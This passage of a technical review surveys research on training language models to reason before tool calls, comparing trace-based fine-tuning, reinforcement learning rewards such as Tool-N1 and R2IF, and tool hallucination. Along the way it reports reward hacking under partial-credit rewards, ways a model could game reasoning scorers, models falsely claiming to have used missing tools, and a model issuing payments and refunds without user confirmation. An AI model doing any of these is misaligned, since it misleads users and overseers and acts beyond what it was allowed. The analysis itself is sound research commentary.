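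A compromise is to train on the reasoning early and reduce this supervision later. *PACT* (Du, Luo et al., 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B alongside reinforcement learning, gradually shortening the part of each expert trace that counted in the loss. On FTRL, a multi-turn benchmark, the model scored 33.21 when the traces were cut at the boundaries between reasoning steps, 30.60 when they were not shortened, and 29.86 when they were cut by token count. The choice of where to cut may therefore matter as much as the decision to shorten the traces.

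### Free reasoning and a fixed sequence of checks

A weight determines how strongly a model imitates a trace, but the trace may still leave out what the call needs. Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, compared free step-by-step reasoning with a template of seven steps:

1. Identify the functions that might serve the request.
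2. Decide whether they are relevant.
3. Examine their documentation.
4. Extract and check the parameter values in the request.
5. Convert types or implied values where necessary.
6. Draft the call.
7. Check the draft again.

They first put these instructions in the prompt, without any training. On BFCL V2, the template beat free reasoning in seven of nine model configurations. The average gain over all nine was 2.1 points, or 1.0 without Qwen-2.5-14B. Neither kind of reasoning was always better than no reasoning. Qwen scored 77.33 with no reasoning, 73.28 with the template and 62.25 with free reasoning. Mistral-7B fell from 57.55 to 46.88 with the template, partly because it struggled to keep to the format. On Nexus, another function-calling benchmark, the template beat free reasoning in six of seven configurations, by 2.7 points on average.

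Some of the benefit came from the instructions alone. GPT-4o in function-calling mode received the template but did not write out the steps, and still improved from 74.79 to 80.26. Its accuracy on the relevance categories, which mainly test abstention, rose from 67% to 85%, but its accuracy on live requests that needed a call fell from 70% to 67%.

For the training experiment, Dang and colleagues built a dataset called ToolGT. They gave GPT-4o-mini each request with the correct call and told it to write the seven steps while pretending not to know the answer. They then had a model write a call from the request, the tools and this reasoning. They kept the 10,830 examples where the new call matched the reference or a language model judged it an acceptable substitute. This filter can confirm that the reasoning leads to the right call, but reasoning that already contains a draft of the call will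 pass easily.

The scores after fine-tuning were:

| Model | BFCL V2: calls only | BFCL V2: free | BFCL V2: template | Nexus: calls only | Nexus: free | Nexus: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.16 | 74.74 | 75.28 | 29.82 | 30.19 | 30.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.51 | 69.16 | 71.40 | 21.78 | 20.55 | 23.17 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 76.44 | 77.72 | 78.63 | 26.46 | 31.00 | 32.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 78.61 | 79.46 | 79.83 | 35.72 | 35.85 | 37.05 |

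On average, training with free reasoning scored 1.8 points higher on BFCL and 1.0 higher on Nexus than training on calls only. The template added a further 1.0 and 1.3 points. After training, reasoning no longer hurt Mistral-7B or Qwen on BFCL, which suggests that prompting them to reason had hurt partly because they were unfamiliar with the format.

The two smallest models mostly got better at declining to call, and their accuracy on some calls fell, which the averages don't show. Compared with training on calls only, the template raised Mistral-7B's relevance score from 46% to 70%, but lowered its accuracy on non-live calls from 83% to 81% and on live calls from 64% to 60%. Llama's relevance score rose from 60% to 76%, while its accuracy on non-live calls fell from 87% to 85%. The two larger models made smaller gains, but their calls also improved.

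Hao and colleagues found the opposite, with free reasoning scoring higher than prescribed reasoning. Their Qwen model scored 78.70 on single-turn BFCL after training on free traces and 76.91 after training on traces that followed a set strategy. However, QwQ-32B wrote the free traces and GPT-4o wrote the prescribed ones, so the difference could come from the model that wrote the traces.

### The same examples with and without a trace

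The table of ToolGT results does not fully isolate the effect of the trace either. A trace that fails the filter removes its example from the training set, so each kind of reasoning can leave a different selection of requests. Dang and colleagues repeated the process with two simpler templates, and also trained models on only the calls in each template's dataset. Mistral-7B's score without reasoning ranged from 47.73 to 66.44. If these runs differed only in their selection of examples, that selection changed the score by more than any trace did.

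Within each selection, adding the trace always raised the overall BFCL score, by 2.2 to 12.9 points for Mistral and 6.8 to 11.3 for Llama. This is the better evidence that the traces themselves helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Llama's baseline without reasoning is 62.76 in this comparison and 69.73 in the main results on the same measure. Using the higher baseline would reduce the template's gain from 11.3 points to 4.4.

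Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) made a direct comparison in *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs*, as Zhang and colleagues later did for Tool-N1. They fine-tuned Breeze-7B, a model for English and Traditional Chinese, on 110,000 function-calling examples and 110,000 ordinary instructions, and trained a second version with a short explanation added before each function call. Accuracy on BFCL was 85.25% without the explanations and 84.44% with them.

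Chen and colleagues suggest that these BFCL problems may not require reasoning. They also measured accuracy only on requests that need a call, so they would have missed any improvement in abstaining when no call is needed, which is where Dang and colleagues' smaller models made most of their gains.

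## Rewarding reasoning without teaching it: Tool-N1 and R2IF

Developers can let a model find its own way of reasoning instead of training it on written traces. They require it to write something between the think tags and reward it when the call is right. NVIDIA trained its Tool-N1 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to call tools this way. In a comparison on equal data, the method did about as well as training on traces, or perhaps slightly better. R2IF, a later method, also scores the content of the reasoning. It raised one small Llama model's accuracy by several points but did little for a larger Qwen model.

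### How Tool-N1 earns its reward

Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models and two existing datasets of tool calls, and didn't need any written reasoning. xLAM supplied 60,000 single-turn requests, and ToolACE supplied 10,500 single-turn requests and 800 conversations. They removed examples that would not parse or that called a tool missing from the list, and split each conversation into single steps, with everything before a step as its context. After this, ToolACE had 8,183 single-turn examples and 1,470 steps from conversations.

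The prompt lists the available tools and tells the model to reason between think tags, then write its call in JSON between a second pair of tags, all in one reply. For each request the model writes five replies, which GRPO compares with one another. The reward for a reply is

$$
R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both pairs of tags are present and the call matches the reference,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
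$$

The software parses the call before comparing it, so argument order does not matter. The tool's name and every argument value must match the reference.

The paper illustrates the rule with a user who wants the top market trends in the US. Slightly simplified, the three sample replies score as follows:

| Reply | Think tags | Call | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both present | `market_trends`, `id` = "us" | 1 |
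| B | Both present | `market_trends`, `id` = "uk" | 0 |
| C | Closing tag missing | `market_trends`, `id` = "us" | 0 |

If these three were the whole group, A would get an advantage of +1.41 and the other two would get −0.71 each, so training would discourage a missing tag as strongly as the wrong country.

In another of the paper's examples, a drone flies from (5, 7) to (10, 15) and on to (20, 25), and the user wants the total distance. The plan in the model's reasoning, to add the lengths of the two legs, is correct and would give 23.6. But the model's three calls compute each point's distance from the origin, and these distances add up to 58.6. A rule that only compares calls with a reference cannot detect that the reasoning and the calls disagree.

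### Traces, reinforcement learning, or both

To compare training methods on the same data, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, write traces for single-turn ToolACE requests. They kept the 5,518 examples with both the correct format and the correct call, and trained Qwen2.5-Instruct on them in several ways. The scores are for BFCL requests that need a call, and the average weights the live and non-live groups equally. The number of correct live requests is calculated from the percentages, which are consistent with a total of 1,351 requests.

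| Training | Non-live | Live | Live requests correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on calls only | 86.40 | 76.54 | 1,034 | 81.47 |
| SFT on traces and calls | 87.54 | 77.87 | 1,052 | 82.71 |
| SFT with traces on half, then reinforcement learning on half | 88.19 | 78.16 | 1,056 | 83.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on half | 87.12 | 78.90 | 1,066 | 83.01 |
| Reinforcement learning on all | 88.23 | 78.24 | 1,057 | 83.24 |

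The first two rows provide the comparison missing for the Arabic model, since they use the same examples and differ only in the traces. Adding the traces raises the score by 1.24 points. Reinforcement learning alone scores another 0.53 points higher without using any text from DeepSeek-R1, although the examples were still selected based on DeepSeek-R1's success. Starting with SFT on traces, a common practice in other domains, brought no benefit here.

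These gaps are small, and the paper reports a single run for each method. On live requests, the two highest averages differ by one correct answer. Doubling the data for reinforcement learning led to nine fewer correct answers on live requests. More data of the same kind should not make a model worse, so this drop is probably noise, but it is larger than the five-request lead of reinforcement learning over SFT with traces. SFT with traces got 18 more live requests right than training on calls alone. If exactly one of those two models was correct on 100 of the live requests, a two-sided sign test would give $p \approx 0.09$.

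Scores also vary between training runs. If repeating a run with a new random seed moved the average score with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. A gap of 0.07 points would then be no evidence of a real difference, 0.53 would be unremarkable, 1.24 would be weak evidence, and the 1.77 points between calls only and reinforcement learning would be suggestive.

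The evaluation setup may affect the scores more than either kind of noise. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 76.95 in the paper's main results but 67.54 in a later table, and the paper does not explain the difference. The version Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 has the same results, including this discrepancy, and still reports no repeated runs.

The paper also compares Tool-N1 with models that other teams had fine-tuned on the same sources, which is weaker evidence because the starting models differ. ToolACE-8B, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Its live and non-live scores average 83.07, although the paper prints 82.57. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B, the average was about 82.2, so reinforcement learning did no better on that model than ordinary fine-tuning had.

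*ToolRL* (2025) independently supports skipping SFT. It used GRPO with a more detailed reward to train three Qwen models and one Llama model, ranging from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For all four, reinforcement learning alone beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning on both BFCL and API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark. The lead on BFCL ranged from 1.6 points for Llama to 19.1 for the largest Qwen. The size of the last gap is doubtful because, in the same table, the results after the initial SFT are identical for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in six of seven columns, which looks like a copying error.

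### Requiring the format and giving partial credit

The full 7-billion-parameter Tool-N1 averages 84.82 on BFCL, slightly above the 83.97 of GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues trained it again with other rewards:

| Reward | Non-live | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, reasoning format required | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| All or nothing, reasoning format not required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |
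| Partial credit for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| Partial credit for format and function name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |

Dropping the format requirement lowers the score by 2.88 points on average, and the model answers 56 fewer live requests correctly. Sampling of the test requests cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, since a sign test would give $p < 0.01$ even if the two models differed on 300 live requests. A quite unlucky training run still could explain it.

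It is less clear that this measures the value of reasoning. The change removes a condition from the reward, and the paper does not report how often the resulting model still reasoned. If the prompt still contained an instruction to reason, the model may have done so most of the time. A cleaner test would use the same reward to train a model that calls tools without reasoning first.

With partial credit, a reply in the right format earned 0.2 even if its call was wrong, and in one version the right function name earned another 0.2. Both versions did worse than the all-or-nothing reward. Zhang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect reward without doing the task. The way GRPO calculates advantages makes this plausible. Suppose all five calls in a group are wrong, but one names the right function. That call earns 0.4 and the others earn 0.2. After GRPO divides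 by the standard deviation, the call that earned 0.4 has an advantage of +2, the same as a single correct call among four failures would get. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all five wrong calls would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

That silence is also the argument for partial credit, since a weak model may rarely produce a perfect call. *ToolRL* gives up to 1 point for format and between −3 and 3 for correctness:

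$$
R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3.
$$

The three terms measure the overlap in tool names, the overlap in parameter names and the number of matching values, and $S_{\max}$ is their highest possible sum. Reply B has the right tool and parameter but the wrong value, so it gets $6 \times 2/3 - 3 = 1$, plus 1 for format. Reply A gets the full 4, and Reply C gets 3 if the parser can still read the call. The advantages are then +1.22 for A, −1.22 for B and 0 for C, so the missing tag is penalized much less than the wrong country.

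Researchers have not settled on either design. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) used a reward like *ToolRL*'s for a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters. *MATCH* (2026) describes another approach, Tool-Zero, which changes the strictness of its scoring between training stages. The R2IF researchers tested both rewards on four small models and two benchmarks, and *ToolRL*'s scored higher in five of the eight comparisons. Tool-N1's result therefore seems specific to its models and data, or to its kind of partial credit.

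Tool-N1's replies did not get longer as it improved, although reinforcement learning had often lengthened reasoning in earlier work on mathematics and code. Over about 140 training steps, the smaller model's average reply length stayed roughly flat and the larger model's fell to a similar level, somewhere between 80 and 180 tokens. The smaller model's shortest replies did grow, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as improved reasoning. A simpler explanation is that replies with little or no reasoning often failed the format check, so training eliminated them.

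### R2IF: scoring what the reasoning contributes

One of Tool-N1's sample replies searches for a hair stylist in "Lafayette, LA". The user had written "Lafayette in Louisiana", and the model's reasoning mentions only that the function needs a city. The call contains a decision that the reasoning leaves out. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, set out to reward models for explaining such decisions. Their reward has three parts:

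$$
R = 3R_{\text{binary}} + R_{\text{CER}} + R_{\text{SMV}}.
$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ resembles Tool-N1's rule. It is 1 if the format is valid and the call is exactly right, and 0 otherwise. The required format is more demanding than Tool-N1's because the prompt requires the model to choose a function and then analyze each parameter in turn.

The Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness Reward (CER) tests whether the reasoning helps another model, which the paper calls the student. The student receives the request $x$ and the reasoning $r$, and writes five continuations. CER is the share of them with the correct call, minus the student's usual success rate on that request:

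$$
R_{\text{CER}} = v(r \mid x) - v_{\text{base}}(x).
$$

The specification-modification-value (SMV) reward examines each parameter. Before training, a language model that can see the correct call writes two short notes per parameter: the specification, a format rule copied from the tool's description, and the modification, the change that turns the user's words into the right value. The score for parameter $p$ is

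$$
s_p = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{spec}_p + \text{mod}_p + \text{val}_p\right).
$$

The first two terms are the semantic similarity between the model's reasoning about $p$ and each note. A similarity below a threshold counts as 0, and so does a missing note. The third term is 1 if the call includes the parameter. $R_{\text{SMV}}$ averages $s_p$ over the parameters of each call and then over the calls. It counts only calls that match the reference exactly, which the binary reward already checks, so the value term adds almost nothing.

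Cheng and colleagues use the example of a user who asks about the weather in San Francisco. The function requires a location in the form "City, State" and a temperature unit. A model they trained using GRPO without the extra rewards names the right function in its reasoning but doesn't address the format, and its call is incomplete. The R2IF model's reasoning identifies that the call needs "CA" and Fahrenheit.

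Suppose the student normally gets this request right 40% of the time, and gets all five continuations right after reading the R2IF model's reasoning. CER is then $1.0 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Suppose also that the reasoning about the location has a similarity of 0.8 to the specification and 0.7 to the modification, and that the unit has no notes. The location scores $(0.8 + 0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.83$, the unit scores $(0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33$, and SMV is their average, 0.58. The total reward is $3 + 0.6 + 0.58 = 4.18$.

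Another reply might make the same correct call with reasoning that only names the weather function. If the student succeeds once in five tries, CER is −0.2. SMV is 0.33, from the value terms alone, and the total is 3.13. An incorrect call would score far less, because the binary term is worth 3 and the other two terms can't make up for losing it. For any given request, every correct, well-formed reply scores at least one point higher than every incorrect one.

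### What the extra rewards added

Cheng and colleagues trained four models on 2,500 ToolACE examples, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. They then removed one component at a time for two of the models. The overall scores below are averages over three kinds of requests, two that need a call and one that does not, so abstention counts for a third of the score. ACEBench is a second tool-use benchmark.

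| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, BFCL | Llama-3.2-3B, ACEBench | Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | Qwen2.5-7B, ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R2IF | 72.21 | 72.90 | 72.14 | 77.17 |
| Without SMV | 69.26 | 72.40 | 71.99 | 76.90 |
| Without CER | 68.35 | 70.60 | 71.84 | 76.57 |
| Without initial SFT | 66.00 | 67.33 | 68.91 | 74.93 |
| Binary reward only | 64.26 | 69.83 | 70.65 | 73.90 |
| *ToolRL*'s reward | 66.26 | 64.23 | 71.57 | 76.27 |

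Cheng and colleagues' headline gain of 34.62 points for R2IF is over the untrained Llama model, which scored 37.59 on BFCL. R2IF beat the binary reward by 7.95 points for Llama and 1.49 for the larger Qwen model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 2.33 points lower than the binary reward on BFCL.

CER and SMV each seem to help the Llama model, especially on live BFCL requests, where its score falls from 56.23 to 48.60 without CER and to 52.54 without SMV. For the larger Qwen model, removing either changes the overall scores by at most 0.6 points. The ACEBench scores for requests that need no tool are all even numbers, which suggests there are 50 such requests. If so, getting one more of them right or wrong would change the overall ACEBench score by 0.67 points, which is more than removing CER or SMV changes it for Qwen.

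The initial SFT made a larger difference than either reasoning reward. This complicates the comparison with the binary reward, because the paper describes that baseline as GRPO alone and mentions no SFT before it. Without SFT, R2IF scores below the binary reward in two of the four columns, including BFCL for Qwen. The paper does not report an experiment with SFT followed by the binary reward alone, which would isolate what CER and SMV contribute together.

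It also conflicts with the finding from Tool-N1 and *ToolRL* that models can skip SFT. R2IF's format may be the reason, since a small model probably needs examples before it can reliably write a separate analysis of each parameter, and until it does, the binary term is always 0.

Absolute scores from these papers are not comparable. The same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gets 86.46% of non-live BFCL requests right in Tool-N1's main results and 55.50% in R2IF's.

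### Better reasoning, or reasoning the scorer likes

The most direct evidence of the reasoning's quality is the average CER over a whole benchmark. For the Llama model on BFCL it is 0.05, so the student was right about 5 percentage points more often with the model's reasoning than without it. With the binary reward, the average was −0.12, so the reasoning made the student less accurate.

The 0.05 average combines −0.05 on non-live requests, 0.07 on live ones and 0.14 on requests that need no tool. The reasoning therefore helps the student most in declining to call a tool. On ACEBench the average is −0.28, which is better than the binary reward's −0.39, but the reasoning still clearly harms the student.

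R2IF also had an advantage in this measurement because its training reward included CER, while the other methods had never trained on it. The student is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, the same base model as the one that scored 0.05, so the two may share phrasing that would not help another reader. Cheng and colleagues tried two Qwen models as students, but these called no tool on nearly every request. They did check that CER ranks replies similarly under other sampling settings, but those checks used the same student.

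There is still a good case for scoring the content of the reasoning. A binary reward reinforces even vague or wrong reasoning when the call is correct. CER at least requires the text to contain something another model can use, which is hard to do with empty phrases. It also adds little training time, 11% per step for the Llama model and 3% for the larger Qwen.

But a model can satisfy CER by writing the finished arguments into its reasoning without justifying them, since the student only has to copy them. SMV is easier to exploit because the specification notes are copied from the tool's description, which is in the model's prompt. Repeating that description should earn a high similarity whether or not the model used it to choose a value.

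The binary term's large weight does not prevent this. It ensures that correct calls score higher than incorrect ones, but when all five replies are correct, the term is the same for each and cancels out. If one of the five scores 4.18 and the others 3.13, GRPO gives the first an advantage of +2, as much as if it had been the only correct call in the group. On requests that the model always answers correctly, training therefore rewards only higher scores from the two reasoning scorers.

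Models trained with R2IF write longer reasoning than those trained with the binary reward. The Llama model uses 163 tokens with R2IF and 99 with the binary reward, though some of the extra length probably comes from the initial SFT. Eight people each rated five tasks, giving R2IF's reasoning an average of 4.775 for faithfulness, compared with 2.275 for the binary reward. They could judge whether the reasoning fitted the call, but not whether it had produced the call.

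Other teams restrict when a content score counts. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) adds it to the reward only if the final answer is right, and caps the total. This protects accuracy, but a model that answers correctly can still earn more reward by writing what the scorer prefers. In *AWPO*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge the coherence and accuracy of the reasoning, and found that adding its score to the outcome reward helped only marginally. Their method ignores the judge on requests where the calls are already nearly as good as they can be, and where the judge's scores would dominate the comparison.

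After training with these limits, a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters scored 52.12 on BFCL's conversations, up from 48.00 before training. It scored 48.12 when training used the combined score throughout, and 41.62 with *ToolRL*'s reward. On live single-turn requests, however, models trained with AWPO scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than those trained with *ToolRL*'s reward at all three sizes tested. Lin and colleagues did not test their other changes to GRPO without the judge, so the gain on conversations may not come from scoring the reasoning.

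## When training to reason makes models invent tools

Zhang and colleagues rewarded Tool-N1 for correct calls and tested it on requests that needed one. Such tests don't measure how a model behaves when no available tool can serve the request. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied that case. They found that reinforcement learning with a think block made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model invent or misuse tools on at least 90% of requests. The same training without the think block had a much smaller effect.

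Reasoning is probably only part of the explanation. The model that reasoned also learned its training task better, and that task never rewarded it for declining. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Requests that no available tool can serve

The benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of simulated environments for testing agents. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o write two requests for each tool. Human reviewers then removed any requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge.

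In the no-tool test, the user names a tool that the model does not have. One user asks the model to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called `get_restaurant_address`. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and found the restaurant at 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA.

In the irrelevant-tool test, the model has only one tool, which cannot do what the user asks. In one case, a user wanted a vehicle to take the Highway 101 Express route because of road construction, but the only tool updated the calibration of the vehicle's sensors. The same Qwen model called the tool anyway. When another user asked it to run a DNA analysis script and the only tool changed vehicle routes, the model correctly declined.

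DeepSeek-R1 judges the replies and counts one as tool hallucination if the tested model claims to have the missing tool, calls it, makes up a replacement or uses the irrelevant tool. A direct answer to the question also counts, so the rates include some ordinary made-up answers. Yin and colleagues checked a sample of the judgments by hand and found most were right, but they give no agreement rate.

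The no-tool test also differs somewhat from an agent's usual work. Its system prompt is just "You are a helpful assistant", with no mention that tools are unavailable, and the user's wording implies that the model has one. The surrounding software can also affect how often a model calls tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with a text-based format and 93.5% with native function calling.

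### Training with and without a think block

For the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a synthetic dataset in which every request requires the model to combine several of the supplied tools. They followed an existing method, ReCall, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues, and its reward depends on the outcome. They then trained a second version to call tools without a think block, using the same data, reward function and settings.

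| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a think block | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a think block | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

On the no-tool test, the two trained models differ by almost 49 percentage points, far more than the choice of 296 requests could explain, but the paper reports no repeated training runs. In the middle row, neither 41.4% nor 63.6% corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 296, so those rates may be averages or may leave out some replies.

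The model trained with a think block still followed instructions almost as well as before. Its score on IFEval, which tests this, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn conversations rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so a developer who watched only BFCL would have concluded that the training had worked.

### Mathematics, distilled models and thinking modes

Yin and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates rose as the model's mathematics improved, though the paper only plots the rise and gives no final figures. When a user asked this model to change the end date of a project timeline, it called a tool for changing vehicle routes and entered the timeline's ID as the route name. The effect therefore does not require training on tool calls. However, the researchers did not train a version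 on mathematics without reasoning, so the effect of the reasoning cannot be separated from that of the training.

They then compared existing models:

| Models compared | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: Instruct, R1-distilled | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: Instruct, R1-distilled | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B: thinking off, on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
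| Qwen3-32B: thinking off, on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507): Instruct, Thinking | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507): Instruct, Thinking | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B: V3, R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2: Instruct, Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

All 16 rates are higher for the reasoning version, which is hard to dismiss. But most of the rises are small, and only the Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B rows compare a model with itself. The largest rises are in the distilled models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but these are poor comparisons. DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter distilled model from a mathematics version of Qwen, so its earlier training also differs from the Instruct model's.

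With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's hallucinations rose from 12 to 16 of the 296 no-tool requests, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 15 to 26. The only large rise within a single model was Qwen3-8B's on the irrelevant-tool test, from 107 requests to 168. Some of those extra calls may have come from the system prompt, because on that test Yin and colleagues gave reasoning models a different one that told them to think first "and then conduct function calling" if needed.

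Other evidence on reasoning and hallucination is mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, so the amount of reasoning does not seem to be the main problem. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, the reasoning model invented no tool names in 309 tasks, while the non-reasoning model invented 97, all in two tasks. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites evidence that reinforcement learning or SFT alone tends to add hallucinations, whereas a full training process that combines both can reduce hallucinations. This might help explain why the rises were small in most models from the large commercial developers.

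### Is the reasoning itself the cause?

Yin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is most closely associated with the reasoning step, since the two training runs differed only in that step. But training with a think block also raised the reward on SynTool by 0.23, compared with 0.06 without one. The model that hallucinated more had learned much more from SynTool, including that every request needs a tool.

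As a crude estimate, suppose hallucination rises in proportion to reward, at the rate seen in the model without a think block. A reward gain of 0.23 would then add about 25 points on the no-tool test and 34 on the irrelevant-tool test. The actual rises were 55 and 45 points, so better learning could account for nearly half of the first rise and three quarters of the second. The relationship may well not be linear, but Yin and colleagues saved the model every 100 training steps, so they could test the version that reasons at the point where its reward was also 0.28.

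The way GRPO calculates advantages makes a link between learning and hallucination plausible. Suppose a correct result earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and a share $p$ of the replies in a group are correct. A reply that declines then has the advantage

$$A_{\text{decline}} = \frac{0-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A reply that declines gets −0.58 if two of the eight replies are correct, and −1.73 if six are. Training therefore discourages declining more strongly as the model improves at the task. If reasoning helps the model succeed, it could indirectly cause hallucination by helping the model learn never to decline.

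Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, explains the mathematics result in a similar way. Every GSM8K problem has a numerical answer and declining earns nothing, so the model learns always to produce something, and the habit carries over to tools. Other training experiments provide some support for this. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that rewarding a Qwen2.5-7B model only for correct mathematics answers increased its rounds of tool calls per problem from 2.2 to 6.8. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found, in a synthetic setting, that as agents improved at the task, they became more likely to call a tool because of superficial cues in the prompt. An added reward for calling tools only when necessary reduced this tendency without lowering accuracy.

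The model may not need to write any reasoning to hallucinate. The paper prints one no-tool example from the model trained with a think block. The user asks for a transfer of $500, and the model replies with a line of code for the transfer and no think block, although its printed reply on the irrelevant-tool test has one. If this example is typical, the 90.2% comes mostly from a habit the model learned in training rather than from reasoning at run time.

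Reasoning can also improve abstention, as it did in the two smallest models that Dang and colleagues trained on reasoning traces. To better test whether reasoning causes tool hallucination, researchers could train models with and without a think block, each on data with and without requests that no tool can serve, and compare them at equal reward. If reasoning itself is the cause, the models that reason should still hallucinate more when training rewards them for declining such requests, but I suspect most of the difference would disappear.

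### Changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues also looked for a mechanism, comparing the Qwen model's internal activations before and after the mathematics training. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's activations before and after training, with one row per input, then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ record how similar the layer makes each pair of inputs, and

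$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the two sets of similarities. A CKA of 1 means that training left the layer's arrangement of the inputs unchanged.

CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. The paper interprets this as collateral damage to the model's handling of tools. But in the model trained on SynTool, CKA fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the first few layers on both kinds of prompt, and the two curves stayed close together. Neither comparison includes the model trained without a think block, so neither can link the changes to reasoning.

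The team also trained linear classifiers to tell correct replies from hallucinated ones using the model's activations. The classifiers did best on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. From about layer 20, their accuracy there was more than 14 points above chance, or roughly 64%. This is fairly weak, and the formula in the paper measures accuracy on the same examples used to train the classifier. The result may help locate where the two kinds of reply diverge, but it does not explain why training made hallucinated replies more common.

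### Teaching a model to decline

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model trained with a think block. They first added an instruction not to use any tool that the prompt had not provided. The hallucination rate barely changed, falling from 90.2% to 87.5% when the prompt provided no tool and from 100% to 98.9% when it provided an irrelevant one.

They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The better reply called the necessary tool if it was available and otherwise admitted that it was missing. This cut hallucination to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the reward on SynTool fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of about half of what the model had gained in training. The model also still hallucinated more than it had at the start.

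The paper concludes that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. One DPO experiment cannot establish this, and there is at least one counterexample among models trained without a focus on reasoning. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) trained models to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information and saying that they cannot answer. They also used preference pairs, but half of these contrasted a correct call with a flawed one, such as one with a wrong value. For their 8-billion-parameter model, tool hallucination with no tools available fell from 19% to 1.2%, while accuracy on live BFCL requests that needed a call went from 62.2% to 62.5%. For their 4-billion-parameter model, however, call accuracy fell from 57.9% to 54.0%. The hallucination rates come from multiple-choice questions, which may be easier than writing a reply.

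Results depend heavily on which examples of declining the model is trained on. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, training Qwen3-4B on public tool-use datasets, which contain many stock refusals, cut its BFCL accuracy on non-live requests that need a call from 88.0% to 31.4%. Filtering out the refusals brought accuracy back to 84.8%, but the model then declined only 75.0% of the requests that no tool fitted, down from 88.8% before training. Adding tasks whose necessary tool was missing did not help. Adding 1,500 near misses, in which the available tool was on the right topic but could not do the job, raised the share declined to 89.6%.

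But training on the near misses had a side effect. In a simulated online shop with unfamiliar tools, the model paid, canceled or refunded without the user's confirmation 64 times in 547 tasks. It did so 24 times when trained without them, and 7 times before any training. Learning to decide whether a tool fits the request apparently made the model less likely to check with the user first.

Very small models may face a trade-off between declining irrelevant requests and calling tools accurately. After training on conversations, the 500-million-parameter model in *HobbyLM* (2026) declined 90.7% of irrelevant requests, up from 15.3%, but its accuracy on simple calls fell from 22.7% to 0.7%. Its developers chose to force a call whenever tools are available. The 270-million-parameter Arabic reasoning model was also trained on requests that needed no tool, but its test set was too one-sided to show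 their effect.

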